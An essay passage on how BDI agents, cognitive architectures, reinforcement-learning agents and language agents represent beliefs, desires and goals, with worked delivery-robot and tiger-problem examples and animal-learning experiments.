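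Rao and Georgeff would split this tree at the chance event into two trees, one for each possible world. In the first, the lift works and the branches are worth 10 and 6. In the second, the lift is broken and they are worth 0 and 6. The agent's beliefs give the probabilities of the two worlds, its desires give the values of the branches, and its intentions contain only the chosen branch.

Their logic then replaces the probabilities and values with yes-or-no answers, so an agent either has a given belief, desire or intention or doesn't. This helps when nobody has good estimates of the numbers, but it loses information. If the lift had only a 0.5 probability of working, its expected utility would fall to 5 and the ramp would be the better choice. An agent that merely regards both worlds as possible can't distinguish this case from the original one.

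A practical BDI program repeats a short cycle. The version below combines Rao and Georgeff's loop with the account in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025), which treats belief revision as a separate step.

1. The program revises its beliefs in the light of new sensor readings and resolves any conflict between the two.
2. It generates options, which are the plans that its current goals and beliefs make available.
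3. It filters the options and adds the selected ones to its intentions.
4. It carries out the next action that an intention calls for.
5. It reconsiders, dropping goals and intentions that it has achieved or now believes impossible.

The last step depends on how firmly the designer wants the agent to keep to its intentions. Rao and Georgeff describe a blindly committed agent, which refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that would conflict with its intentions. A single-minded agent gives up an intention when its beliefs change, and an open-minded one also does so when its desires change. Blind commitment violates a belief's direction of fit, since the agent rejects accurate information to protect a plan. A simple loop in the textbook *An Introduction to Multiagent Systems* has a related weakness. An agent running it observes, deliberates, makes a plan and executes all of it before observing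 again, so a robot would finish a delivery even if the customer cancelled partway through.

Rao and Georgeff's air traffic system, OASIS, ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once and was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data when they wrote. The agent that set the landing order was single-minded, meaning that it kept to that order until it believed that every aircraft had landed or that the next one could not arrive on time. A system following classical decision theory would have recalculated the whole order whenever the wind changed, even if every aircraft could still arrive on time.

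They also report that changing tactics in an air-combat simulator took less than a day, down from two months, after plans replaced its FORTRAN rules. This report comes from the software's developers, and the switch to a higher-level language probably accounts for much of the improvement.

### A delivery robot with a low battery

Rao later condensed the design into a small programming language called AgentSpeak. In that style, part of a delivery robot's plan library might look like this:

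```
+!deliver(P, Flat) : battery(B) & B >= 30
    <- !at(depot); pick_up(P); !at(Flat); put_down(P).

+!deliver(P, Flat) : battery(B) & B < 30
    <- !charge_up; !deliver(P, Flat).

+!charge_up : true
    <- !at(charger); plug_in.
```

The part before each colon is the event that triggers the plan, here the arrival of a goal. The part between the colon and the arrow is a condition that the robot's beliefs must meet. The steps come after the arrow, and an exclamation mark shows that a step is a subgoal, for which the robot needs another plan. Words that start with a capital letter stand for whatever value fits.

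The battery sensor reports a charge of 15%, so the robot's belief store contains `battery(15)`. A customer then orders parcel 7 for flat 12, which adds the goal `deliver(p7, flat_12)`. The first two plans match this goal, but the first requires a charge of at least 30%, so only the second is available. The robot adopts it as an intention, and its first step creates the subgoal of charging.

The robot puts the charging plan on top of the delivery plan in a stack, carries out the charging plan, then returns to the delivery plan. By then the sensor has changed the belief to `battery(100)`. When the goal of delivering parcel 7 comes up again, the first plan is now available, and the robot sets off for the depot.

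Suppose an engineer changes only the belief, writing `battery(80)` into the store just before the order arrives, although the real charge is still 15%. The robot's goal stays the same, but it selects the first plan and heads for the depot with too little power. The sensor may correct the belief a second later, but the robot will carry on, because AgentSpeak checks a plan's condition only when selecting the plan. Someone has to write another plan to handle a battery that runs low on the way.

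If she changes only the goal, from flat 12 to flat 30, the robot still charges first and then delivers the parcel there. She could also replace the delivery goal with the goal of reporting the battery level, which requires adding one plan. The robot would then stay where it is and use the same belief to report 15%.

### Where the separation leaks

The number 30 in the delivery plans combines a fact with a preference. A delivery might use 20% of the battery, with the other 10% as a margin chosen by someone who doesn't want the robot to get stranded. The number could be lowered because a new motor is more efficient or because the owner is willing to take more risk, and someone reading the plan later couldn't tell which was the reason.

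A plan can also respond to a belief without any goal having arrived:

```
+battery(B) : B < 10
    <- !charge_up.
```

With this plan in its library, the robot will drive to the charger at 9% battery even if an engineer has emptied its goal store. No entry in any store represents the aim of staying charged. Like the hen's food call, the plan combines the fact that the battery is low with that aim.

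OASIS mixed the two stores in a similar way, on a larger scale. An aircraft could have met its arrival time in many ways, including flying low at full speed, but the programmers gave the aircraft agents plans only for the most fuel-efficient routes. Rao and Georgeff, like Bratman and colleagues, class an agent's library of plans among its beliefs, as information about which actions achieve which results. In OASIS, the library also functioned as a preference for saving fuel, which someone inspecting the agents' listed desires would not have found.

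Beliefs can also remove goals. If the robot wrongly comes to believe that flat 12 doesn't exist, the last step of the loop will delete the delivery goal as impossible, and correcting the belief later will not restore it. Bratman and colleagues suggest that the desire behind a plan may outlast the plan and can prompt the agent to deliberate again. A delivery company could achieve this by keeping the customer's order in a separate record that isn't deleted when the robot's beliefs change.

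Some BDI logics build the dependence into their definitions. Under a rule called weak realism, an agent that desires *p* must not believe that the opposite is inevitable:

Desire(*p*) → ¬Belief(inevitably ¬*p*)

This suits a robot with work to do, but it excludes wishes for the impossible, which people often have. Under a different rule, called realism, an agent desires whatever it believes. The rule follows from requiring every world the agent desires to be one it thinks possible, because anything true in all the worlds it thinks possible is then true in all the worlds it desires. A robot that believes its tyres will wear would count as wanting them to wear. Rao and Georgeff avoid this in some of their logics by requiring only that the two sets of worlds overlap. They also say informally that desires may conflict, although their axioms require desires to be consistent.

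Many AgentSpeak programs have no lasting store of desires. A goal arrives as an event, the robot selects a plan for it, and after that the goal exists only as part of an intention. An engineer who wants to redirect the parcel halfway through the delivery has to find `flat_12` in the stack of partly completed plans. The division into beliefs, desires and intentions is still useful for describing the program, but by this stage there is no separate store of desires for her to open and edit, as there is for beliefs.

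### Facts, goals and preferences in Soar and ACT-R

Two other long-running designs, Soar and ACT-R, divide beliefs and goals differently. Both are cognitive architectures, fixed frameworks in which researchers build models of many kinds of thinking. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom developed Soar as a general problem solver, and John Anderson developed ACT-R mainly to model human performance in psychology experiments.

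Soar keeps a description of the current situation in its working memory, and programmers usually put the description of the goal there too. A delivery robot running on Soar could store its position and its destination in the same format. Preferences take a different form. Rules create them by proposing and comparing possible actions, for example by marking charging as better than driving when the battery is low. If the preferences don't settle the choice, Soar reaches an impasse and creates a subgoal to resolve it. Soar therefore creates some goals because it lacks information about what to do next, not because a person requested them.

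ACT-R keeps facts in a declarative memory made up of small records called chunks. The current goal is also a chunk, but it sits in a separate goal buffer, where rules can respond to it. When the model finishes with a goal and clears the buffer, the chunk moves into declarative memory, so the one that directed the robot to flat 12 becomes a memory of having had that goal. Its content and format stay the same, but different rules can now use it. This supports classifying a state by its present role.

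ACT-R represents preferences as numbers attached to rules. If two rules fit the situation, the model tends to use the one with the higher number. It can adjust these numbers as rewards come in. A high number on the rule "if the battery is low, charge" doesn't show whether charging is valuable in itself or only because it makes deliveries possible. The same ambiguity arises on a larger scale in agents trained entirely by reward.

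### Brooks's case for having neither store

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued that robots would do better without a central store of beliefs or goals. A robot that builds a complete model of a room before it moves is slow, and its model is out of date as soon as someone moves a chair. Brooks preferred to have the robot sense the chair again when it needed to. He built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors almost directly. One layer kept the robot from hitting things, and a higher one made it wander. Higher layers could override lower ones.

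Herbert, a robot from Brooks's laboratory, collected empty drink cans from people's desks. One part of Herbert steered towards a can and stopped in front of it, but sent the arm no signal that a can was there. The arm started to move when its own circuits detected that the wheels had stopped. Brooks had not built in a belief that there was a can on the desk or a desire to pick it up, though an observer would naturally describe Herbert as having both.

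Bratman and colleagues mention Brooks in a footnote as one of the researchers who deal with limited time by removing explicit symbol manipulation while the agent is acting. This works well when the robot can sense what it needs to know at the moment it needs it, as Herbert could with the can on the desk. It is harder to see how it would work for the delivery robot, which can't see flat 12 from the depot or detect from the charger that a customer cancelled an hour ago. The philosopher David Kirsh made a more general version of this objection in 1991, arguing that much of what people do depends on things they can't currently perceive.

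Brooks's laboratory soon built a robot that needed some of this information. As it moved around, Maja Matarić's robot Toto recorded landmarks in a network of small behaviours, and it could find its way back to one that a person chose. The network was a kind of map, but the behaviours that stored the landmarks also worked out the route, with no separate planner reading a central list. Herbert showed that a useful robot can work without either store. Toto had a memory, but didn't need a database to hold it. An engineer couldn't change an arbitrary fact or goal in either robot without altering other parts of the machine.

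### Learned components and shared vocabularies

Current BDI research often keeps the old cycle and uses machine learning for some of its steps. A vision network could examine a parcel and write `damaged(p7)` into the belief store, and the agent's plans would then determine what to do. An engineer can still separate the fact from the goal, although she can't easily see how the network arrived at the fact. If the network instead proposed "return this parcel" directly from the picture, its output would combine a judgement about the parcel's state with a policy on damaged goods.

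Agiollo and Omicini worry that developers are abandoning the BDI categories. They adopt the term "eliminativism" for the attitude that terms such as belief and intention are unnecessary once a powerful learned model performs the task. They think this attitude may be harmless in small systems but weakens the engineering of larger ones. In their survey, they try to reverse the trend by sorting existing systems according to which part of the BDI cycle each learned component performs. They also count the text that some language-model agents keep about their surroundings as a belief base, even if the developers never called it one.

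In *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency*, Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues (2025) try to give different programs a common vocabulary for these states. They present an ontology, a formal scheme of categories and relations that software can search. It links each belief, desire or intention to the state of the world it is about, so a belief that the parcel is at flat 12 and a desire for it to be there can point to the same entry. They designed it to answer questions such as which beliefs motivated a desire, which desire an intention fulfils, and how a state has changed over time.

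Zuppiroli and colleagues tested whether the ontology helped language models detect logical inconsistencies and describe mental states coherently. They also connected it to a reasoning platform that converts database entries into an agent's beliefs and back. Such a record would help someone investigating a delivery that went wrong. But a link from a belief to a desire explains the robot's behaviour only if the program used that belief to form the desire. If a language model writes the links afterwards, they may be plausible without reflecting how the program formed the desire.

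### Language agents that write down their goals

Language agents have this problem in the stores themselves. They combine a language model with ordinary software that saves text and feeds it back to the model. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue in *AI Wellbeing* (2025) that such agents have beliefs and desires according to most leading theories.

Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Joon Sung Park and colleagues created in 2023. Each agent in the town starts with a written description of its occupation, relationships and goals. The software adds each agent's observations to a text file called a memory stream. The language model rates the importance of these memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for each day. One agent's description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It invited other agents, asked what they would like to do there,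 and worked their answers into its plans.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini propose that such an agent believes something when its memory stream contains a sentence stating it, and desires something when the stream contains a sentence of the form "You desire that ...". They then consider philosophers who hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. The party planner seems to have such dispositions. It also has beliefs and desires on Dennett's view, since the goal of holding a party makes sense of many otherwise unconnected conversations.

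Jerry Fodor required more, namely internal states that have content, have causal powers, and largely obey the generalizations of everyday psychology. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini answer that English sentences have content, and that the sentences in the memory stream directly affect what the agent does. They accept that theories that require conscious experience, or that define belief by the detailed workings of human psychology, would give a different result.

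The claim about causes is the most doubtful step. The file affects behaviour only through the language model, which has already learned a great deal in training. If someone deleted every sentence about restaurants from the memory stream, the agent might still suggest booking a table for dinner. An agent whose file contained the sentence "You desire to insult your guests" might still greet them politely. In either case, something in the trained network would have the causal role that the theory assigns to the text.

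The format also makes the two harder to separate. "You desire that the party succeed" is a statement about the agent, and it can be stored in the same memory stream as "The café opens at eight". An AgentSpeak interpreter treats goals and beliefs differently because a programmer wrote separate rules for them. Smallville's software partly separates them by passing goals to the planning step, but the language model still has to respond to one sentence as an aim and to another as information. The model could also treat the sentence about the party as a fact about a character whose behaviour it is predicting.

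Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini can reply that a belief can cause an action without being its only cause. Editing the file would show how much each sentence contributes. Suppose an experimenter changes the date of the party in one agent's memory, and in another agent's memory replaces the desire for a party with a desire for a quiet evening. If the first agent invites the same guests for the new date and the second stops inviting people, both sentences have roughly the roles that the theory gives them. If the second agent keeps inviting people, either another entry in the memory stream still mentions the party or the aim comes from the network's training. The experimenter can find such an entry by searching the text, but to find an aim that comes from training she has to measure activity inside the model.

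## Which parts of a planning or reinforcement-learning agent play each role

A language agent's text files hold only some of its aims, and training supplies the rest. Engineers describe training with a mathematical framework in which one part resembles beliefs and another resembles desires. Both parts are easy to find in an agent that plans, but some learning agents end up with neither.

### Transitions and rewards

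A Markov decision process is the standard description of an agent that makes one choice after another. As Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) define it in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, it has four parts:

- *S*, the set of states the world can be in.
- *A*, the set of actions the agent can take.
- *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), the transition function, which gives the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*.
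- *R*(*s*, *a*), the reward function, which gives the expected immediate reward for taking action *a* in state *s*.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, however the agent got there. Later rewards count for less than immediate ones, because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The value of a state, *V\**(*s*), is the discounted total that the agent can expect from there if it always chooses as well as possible. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, defines it:

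*V\**(*s*) = max over *a* of [ *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *V\**(*s′*) ]

The sum runs over all possible next states *s′*. The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted expected value of the next state. Each state has one such equation, and together the equations have a single solution.

Suppose the delivery robot goes forward from the depot to a hall, where it can turn left to flat 12 or right to flat 30. Handing over the parcel earns 10 at flat 12 and 6 at flat 30, and ends the trip. Moving earns nothing, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. Flat 12 has a value of 10. In the hall, turning left is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 and turning right is worth 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. The hall takes the higher value, 9, so the depot has a value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1.

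*T* is the belief-like part of this planner and *R* the desire-like part. If *T* gives the left turn a probability of 1 of reaching flat 12, but rubbish blocks that corridor on half the trips, *T* is wrong and needs correcting. *R* is not wrong even if nobody ever delivers a parcel to flat 12. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) similarly describe the standard framework as having a descriptive part and a prescriptive one, though they doubt that animals separate the two in this way. They also point out that designers define the states without mentioning reward, whereas a reward function can only assign numbers to the states it is given. If *S* doesn't record whether the parcel is upside down, no reward function over *S* can favour keeping it upright.

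An engineer can change *T* or *R* alone. If the left corridor is blocked on half the trips, and those trips end with nothing, she updates *T*. Turning left is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 × 10 = 4.5, and the robot turns right. If she clears the corridor but cuts the payment at flat 12 from 10 to 5, she updates *R*. Turning left is again worth 4.5, and the robot again turns right. Butlin's *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) describes a learning algorithm, R-Max, that keeps two such tables, one for transitions and one for rewards. It fills in both from experience and picks actions by calculating a fixed number of steps ahead.

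The formal definition doesn't completely separate facts from values, because *R*(*s*, *a*) is an *expected* reward and so depends on how likely each result is. If the customer at flat 12 is out half the time, the entry for handing over the parcel falls from 10 to 5, although a successful delivery is still worth 10. To keep the customer's absences out of *R*, the engineer has to attach the reward to the result and put the probability of that result in *T*.

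### Belief states and the tiger problem

The robot in this example always knows where it is. Real robots often don't, since one corridor can look much like another. A partially observable Markov decision process adds a set of observations and a function *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*), the probability of observing *o* after action *a* has led to state *s′*. The agent keeps a probability for every state it might be in, and researchers call this whole distribution its belief state, *b*. After each action and observation it calculates a new one:

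*b′*(*s′*) = *O*(*s′*, *a*, *o*) Σ *T*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) *b*(*s*) ÷ Pr(*o* | *a*, *b*)

The divisor just makes the probabilities add up to 1. *R* does not appear in the formula, so two agents with opposite rewards should have the same belief state if they start with the same one, take the same actions and make the same observations.

Kaelbling and colleagues considered storing only the most probable state but rejected this because an agent also needs to know how unsure it is. A lost robot may do better to read a sign than to set off from its best guess. In their best-known example, the tiger problem, an agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. Opening the prize door brings a reward of 10, and opening the tiger's door brings a penalty of 100. The agent can also listen, for a penalty of 1, and hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the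 time.

At first each side has a probability of 0.5. If the agent hears the tiger on the left, the probability that it is there rises to 0.85. If it then hears the tiger on the left again, the probability rises to

0.85² ÷ (0.85² + 0.15²) = 0.7225 ÷ 0.745 ≈ 0.97

Suppose the agent has heard one sound and has a single decision left. Opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Listening has a reward of −1, so the agent listens, even though it can no longer use what it hears. If the penalty for a mistake were only 10, opening the door would have an expected reward of 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 10 = 7, and the agent would open it. The belief is 0.85 in both cases, and only the reward function differs.

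A change of belief can also change the action. With the original penalty of 100 and one decision left, opening a door is better than listening once the probability is above 0.9. Two agreeing sounds raise the agent's probability to 0.97, and opening the door then has an expected value of about 6.7.

The reward function doesn't reward knowledge, and it subtracts 1 each time the agent listens. The agent listens because what it hears can improve the expected reward of a later choice by more than 1, and the Bellman equation, applied to belief states, takes this into account. Kaelbling and colleagues found that with two decisions left, the agent always listens first, whatever it believes. Opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door again, so an agent that opened one immediately would have nothing useful to do with its last turn. Someone who watched the agent listen might say that it wanted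 to know where the tiger was. That desire would be instrumental, derived from the rewards and the probabilities together.

Updating a belief state and consulting it at every step can take a lot of computation. Kaelbling and colleagues showed that in many problems a program can work out the policy in advance and store it as a small graph. When the tiger problem is repeated indefinitely, an agent following the graph keeps listening until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other, which requires a counter but no probabilities.

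The counter is still belief-like, since it changes with the sounds. But the "twice" in the rule mixes belief-like and desire-like elements, as does the 30% battery threshold in the delivery robot's plans. The agent would need a lead of five sounds if listening were only 65% accurate, while a lead of one would be enough if the penalty for a mistake were only 10. Someone who found the rule without the calculation behind it could not tell how much it reflected the accuracy of listening and how much it reflected the penalty.

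### A prediction that steers

A value function mixes belief-like and desire-like information more thoroughly. Turning left had a value of 4.5 both when rubbish blocked the left corridor on half the trips and when the corridor was clear but the engineer had cut the reward. An agent that stored only the values of the two turns could not distinguish these cases.

A value function can reasonably be called belief-like, because it estimates the total reward to come and the estimate can be wrong. Temporal-difference learning, a common way of learning a value function, works equally well for forecasting the weather. Haas, in *Reinforcement learning*, gives an example that goes back to the computer scientist Richard Sutton. On Monday a forecaster puts the chance of rain on Saturday at 90%, and on Tuesday she puts it at 60%. She can learn from this before Saturday by lowering the figure she gives in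 conditions like Monday's. Nobody would call her forecasts desires for rain, so it is odd to call an estimate a desire because it predicts reward instead.

The case for calling a value estimate desire-like is that the agent goes wherever the estimate is highest. Haas defends a version of this view in her valuational theory of desire, which holds that an organism desires something if it unconsciously attributes either reward or expected value to that thing. In her example, drinking a cup of coffee is rewarding in itself. Grinding the beans is not, but it has a high expected value because it leads to the drinking, and someone making coffee does seem to want to grind them.

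Timothy Schroeder's reward theory of desire, to which Haas offers hers as an alternative, covers only the desire for the coffee. Schroeder meant it as a theory of wanting things for their own sake and deliberately left out wanting them as a means. He holds that to desire that P is to use one's capacity to represent that P so as to make P count as a reward. He based this on neuroscience, particularly the brain's dopamine system, whose activity closely follows the errors that a temporal-difference learner calculates. On this theory, the reward function is desire-like, but expected value need not count as desire.

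How the rest of the system uses a learned estimate seems to matter more to its role than how the system learned it. A broadcaster can show viewers a chess engine's estimate of the chance of winning as a bar beside the board, where it is only information. When the engine uses the same estimate to select moves, the estimate also makes one move more attractive than another, as an instrumental desire would.

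A stored value differs from an ordinary instrumental desire because it is no longer connected to the reasons for it. Even when those reasons no longer hold, it stays high until new experience or a fresh calculation lowers it. By contrast, a person who wants to grind beans for coffee, but can't stand it black, will usually stop wanting to grind them when she learns she is out of milk. A planner can do the same by recalculating.

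### A policy without a model

Q-learning is a widely used method that stores such values and does without a transition model. The agent keeps a number *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each action in each state, which estimates the discounted reward that will follow. After each step it compares that number with the reward *R* it has just received plus the discounted value of the best action *a′* in the new state *s′*. The difference is the temporal-difference error:

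*R* + γ *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)

The agent then adjusts *Q*(*s*, *a*) to reduce the error. Suppose the delivery robot starts with every *Q*(*s*, *a*) at 0, removes the whole error at each update and happens to go to flat 12 on its first three trips. On the first trip, it learns that handing over the parcel is worth 10. On the second, it learns that turning left in the hall is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, and on the third that going forward from the depot is worth 8.1. These are the numbers the planner calculated, but this robot never recorded where a left turn leads and has no table of rewards.

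Butlin argues that such a learner is still an agent with a goal. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, which requires an internal state that correlates with something in the environment and, through learning, comes to cause a certain behaviour partly because of that correlation. In Butlin's example, a bird learns to peck at red pellets. The state of its visual system that correlates with red pellets comes to cause the pecking, and for Dretske, being in that state amounts to believing that red pellets are there.

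Butlin thinks this condition is too easy to satisfy. AlexNet, a 2012 program that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, develops internal patterns that correlate with pandas and learns to output "panda" because of them, but it isn't pursuing anything. In training it received the correct label for each picture, and its answers had no effect on which picture came next. He therefore requires a learning process that is sensitive to the consequences of the system's outputs. Q-learning meets this requirement because it raises the estimated value of an action that brings no immediate reward but makes a later one possible. His example is a program that learned to play Atari video games from the screen images and the score.

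On this account, the goal belongs to the whole system and depends on its history. Butlin therefore accepts that an agent still has its goal after engineers freeze it at the end of training so that it can no longer learn. He also accepts that a second program that learned to copy the agent's moves from labelled examples has no goal, even if it makes exactly the same moves. His argument also led him to deny that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents. That argument doesn't exclude models later trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, as the models in language agents often are.

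Psychologists who study animals draw a different line, between goal-directed behaviour and habit. The forum post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses a comparison from the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, in which model-based methods correspond to goal-directed behaviour and model-free methods to habit. On this comparison, a Q-learner acts from habit because it is model-free. Ward's condition on directive states gives a similar result, because the Q-learner's value of 9 for turning left has no effect separable from turning left.

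These verdicts conflict less than they seem to, because they answer different questions. Butlin, who notes that he is not using "goal" in the psychologists' sense, asks whether the robot's behaviour is *for* anything. Someone who has to redirect the robot asks whether any part of it holds the goal. In R-Max, she can raise the stored reward for flat 30 from 6 to 20, and the next calculation will send the robot there. The Q-learner has no stored reward to edit, so she has to change the reward in the robot's surroundings and let it make enough trips to learn the new values. So the Q-learner may well have a goal, but it has no desire-like state that stores it. By the same test, the planner has the clearest desire-like state, yet Butlin would not count it as an agent if a programmer supplied its whole model, because it would have learned nothing.

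### Where the reward is

In most machine-learning experiments, the reward comes from a program that the researchers wrote, which checks what the agent did and sends it a number. Haas describes this kind of reward as a way for the researcher to communicate what the agent should achieve. Belief-like and desire-like states must be internal to the agent, so a reward function on the researcher's computer is neither kind of state. It expresses the researcher's desire, which the agent may or may not come to share.

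Animals have no researcher to give them rewards, a problem Keno Juechems and Christopher Summerfield call the paradox of reward. The taste of an apple reaches an animal through its senses like any other observation, so something inside the animal has to turn it into a reward. Evolution may have supplied this conversion for basic needs such as food and water. Juechems and Summerfield add that people may set goals for themselves, such as going to graduate school, and generate reward according to how close they are to reaching them. In either case the conversion happens inside the animal, which makes it a much better candidate for a desire-like state than a reward supplied from outside.

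Sutton and Barto treat reward as the agent's goal. According to their reward hypothesis, all of an agent's goals and purposes can be understood as maximizing expected cumulative reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 for treating reward as a training signal that strengthens whatever computations led to it. On his view, the trained agent need not aim at reward or even represent it.

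*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, a forum post, combines the two descriptions. One component of its imagined agent acts on desires about things in the agent's world model. A separate process compares these desires with the reward function, which the post treats as a thing in the world, and keeps adjusting them to match. The whole system maximizes reward, while the component that makes the decisions pursues outcomes such as parcels being delivered or coffee being drunk. This seems the right way to describe an agent with such parts, and it allows for desires that don't match the reward function. If the reward program always gave reward at flat 12, and flat 12 had the only blue door in the building, the process might leave the agent with a desire for parcels to reach blue doors, which would fit the rewards in training perfectly.

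After training, engineers often switch the reward off and let the agent run with a fixed policy. Taken literally, Schroeder's theory implies that a delivery robot then loses any intrinsic desires it had, because nothing counts as a reward for it any more, even though it makes its deliveries as before. The more widely held action-based theory avoids this result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this theory holds that Nora desires tea if she is disposed to get herself some, whatever she feels or thinks about it. By the same test, the robot can keep its desires with its policy fixed, since it is still disposed to take parcels to flat 12. Schroeder's theory does better with some other desires, such as those about the past, which nobody can act on.

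Haas suggests that we may eventually do better replacing the everyday notion of desire with the technical notions of reward and expected value. We could then at least describe a frozen robot clearly: its designers trained it with reward, it may still store expected values, and it no longer receives reward.

### Designs that separate the two again

An engineer who wants the speed of a learned policy and a goal she can change could, for example, use a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal as an extra input. A single network maps the robot's current state *s* and a destination *g* to an action. The engineer trains it on many destinations and can then switch from flat 12 to flat 30 without retraining it.

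Such a policy can also learn from its failures. In 2017 Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced a method that relabels a failed attempt with the result it achieved. If the robot sets off for flat 12 but arrives at flat 30, the trip becomes an example of how to reach flat 30. This works because the route to flat 30 is the same whatever the robot's goal was.

The input *g* is desire-like in much the same way as the warehouse robot's register Y. The robot's knowledge of which corridor leads where is harder to isolate because it is spread through the network. If a corridor closes permanently, the robot has to learn new routes by trial and error. The separation between goal and knowledge also holds only for goals similar to those in training. A robot trained on flats 1 to 40 may not act sensibly when given "the roof" as a goal.

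The successor representation, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, keeps the rewards in a separate list. For each state, the agent stores how often it expects to be in every other state from then on, with later visits discounted. These numbers form a table *M*, and multiplying it by the list of rewards *r* gives the values:

*V* = *Mr*

If *P* holds the probabilities of moving from each state to each other state under the agent's present policy, then *M* = 1 + γ*P* + γ²*P*² + …, where 1 stands for the identity matrix and counts the visit in progress. For the delivery robot, which always turns left in the hall, the numbers are:

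| Starting from | Depot | Hall | Flat 12 | Flat 30 | Value if *r* = (0, 0, 10, 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0 | 8.1 |
| Hall | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 9 |
| Flat 12 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Flat 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

If the payment at flat 12 doubles, the agent changes one number in *r*, and the values of the depot and the hall also double without any new trips. A Q-learner would have to update the values of the earlier locations one step at a time.

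*M* contains more than facts about the building, although it looks like the belief-like half of the pair. Suppose the reward at flat 12 drops to 0 and the reward at flat 30 becomes 10. The table then gives both the depot and the hall a value of 0, because the robot always turns left and never visits flat 30. The 0 in the top right corner would be the same if the right-hand corridor were bricked up. It records where the robot goes, which depends on where the rewards used to be.

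Storing a separate row for each action partly helps. In the hall, the row for turning right would include 0.9 future visits to flat 30, so the robot could immediately calculate that turning right is worth 9. At the depot, the row for going forward is still based on turning left afterwards and gives a value of 0, so the robot would have no reason to set off. A planner that stored *T* could work out the whole new route, but it would need more computation for each decision.

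### Motives without rewards

In all these designs, the agent's aims come from reward or from a destination that somebody enters. Sloman (2009), in *Architecture-Based Motivation vs Reward-Based Motivation*, objected to the common assumption that an agent can want something only because it expects a reward. He argued that an agent's architecture can contain mechanisms that create a motive whenever certain conditions arise, much as a reflex creates a movement. The agent need not expect to gain anything by acting on the motive. Evolution may have preserved such a mechanism because animals that had it did better, but the individual animal may know nothing about that benefit.

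A builder could program the delivery robot to form a goal of finding out what is behind an unfamiliar door whenever it passes one and has no orders. This rule adds a goal, whereas a reflex would move the wheels directly. A planner then works out how to achieve the goal, and an urgent parcel can displace it. Months later, the robot may use what it found to get round a blocked corridor, even though no part of it calculated that benefit when it looked behind the door.

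A robot with Sloman's kind of mechanism becomes interested in an unfamiliar door only when it comes across one. A defender of reward can say that it behaves as if each new door were worth a point, and that may be accurate enough in ordinary conditions. But a robot that maximized those points would go looking for unfamiliar doors, and might plan its delivery routes to pass as many as possible.

A reward function over a given set of states also cannot capture every aim. Amir and colleagues cite recent theoretical work to this effect. Suppose, for example, that the robot calls at flats 12 and 30 and can ring or knock at each, and that its owner wants it either to ring at both or to knock at both. If both policies earn the maximum, ringing and knocking must be equally good at each flat. Ringing at one and knocking at the other then earns just as much, by the Bellman equation. The owner can express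 what she wants only by adding to the state a record of what the robot did at the first door.

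## Testing an agent by changing its outcomes or its facts

An engineer can tell a planner from a Q-learner by checking whether it contains a table of transitions. This check is impossible in a rat and difficult in a large neural network, whose parts are unlabelled. Animal psychologists have two tests that rely only on behaviour. They train an animal to work for food, then change either the food's value to the animal or whether working still produces food, and see whether the animal keeps working.

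Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in 1990 that these tests could show when an animal has beliefs and desires. As Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won’t Go Away*, restate it, an action deserves that sort of explanation only if experiments show that it comes from a desire and an instrumental belief working together rationally. An instrumental belief is a belief that the action causes a certain outcome. This gives two criteria:

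- **Desire:** if the outcome becomes worthless to the animal, it should stop working for it.
- **Belief:** if the action no longer causes the outcome, and the animal has had a chance to find this out, it should also stop.

The main rival explanation is habit. Edward Thorndike, who timed cats escaping from boxes in the 1890s, concluded that a reward strengthens the link between a situation and a response. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, points out that on this theory the animal learns nothing about the reward itself. The cat pulls the string because pulling it worked before, so changing the food's value should not immediately change how the cat responds.

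### Making the food worthless

Early experiments on this question did not separate expectation from habit. In one from Edward Tolman's laboratory, rats ran a maze nine times for bran mash, then found sunflower seeds instead on the tenth run. On the eleventh they ran more slowly than before, and more slowly than rats that had only ever received seeds. This suggests that they expected the mash, but because they had found the seeds at the end of the maze, the disappointing meal could have directly weakened their habit of running.

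Adams and Dickinson (1981) avoided this by changing the value of the food away from the place where rats worked for it. Their rats pressed a lever for one food and received another whatever they did. The experimenters then took the lever away and made some rats ill after they ate the earned food and others ill after they ate the free food. When the lever came back, it delivered nothing, so the rats could learn nothing new from pressing it. The rats with an aversion to the earned food pressed significantly less than those with an aversion to the free food. Both groups had been ill, so illness alone can't explain the difference.

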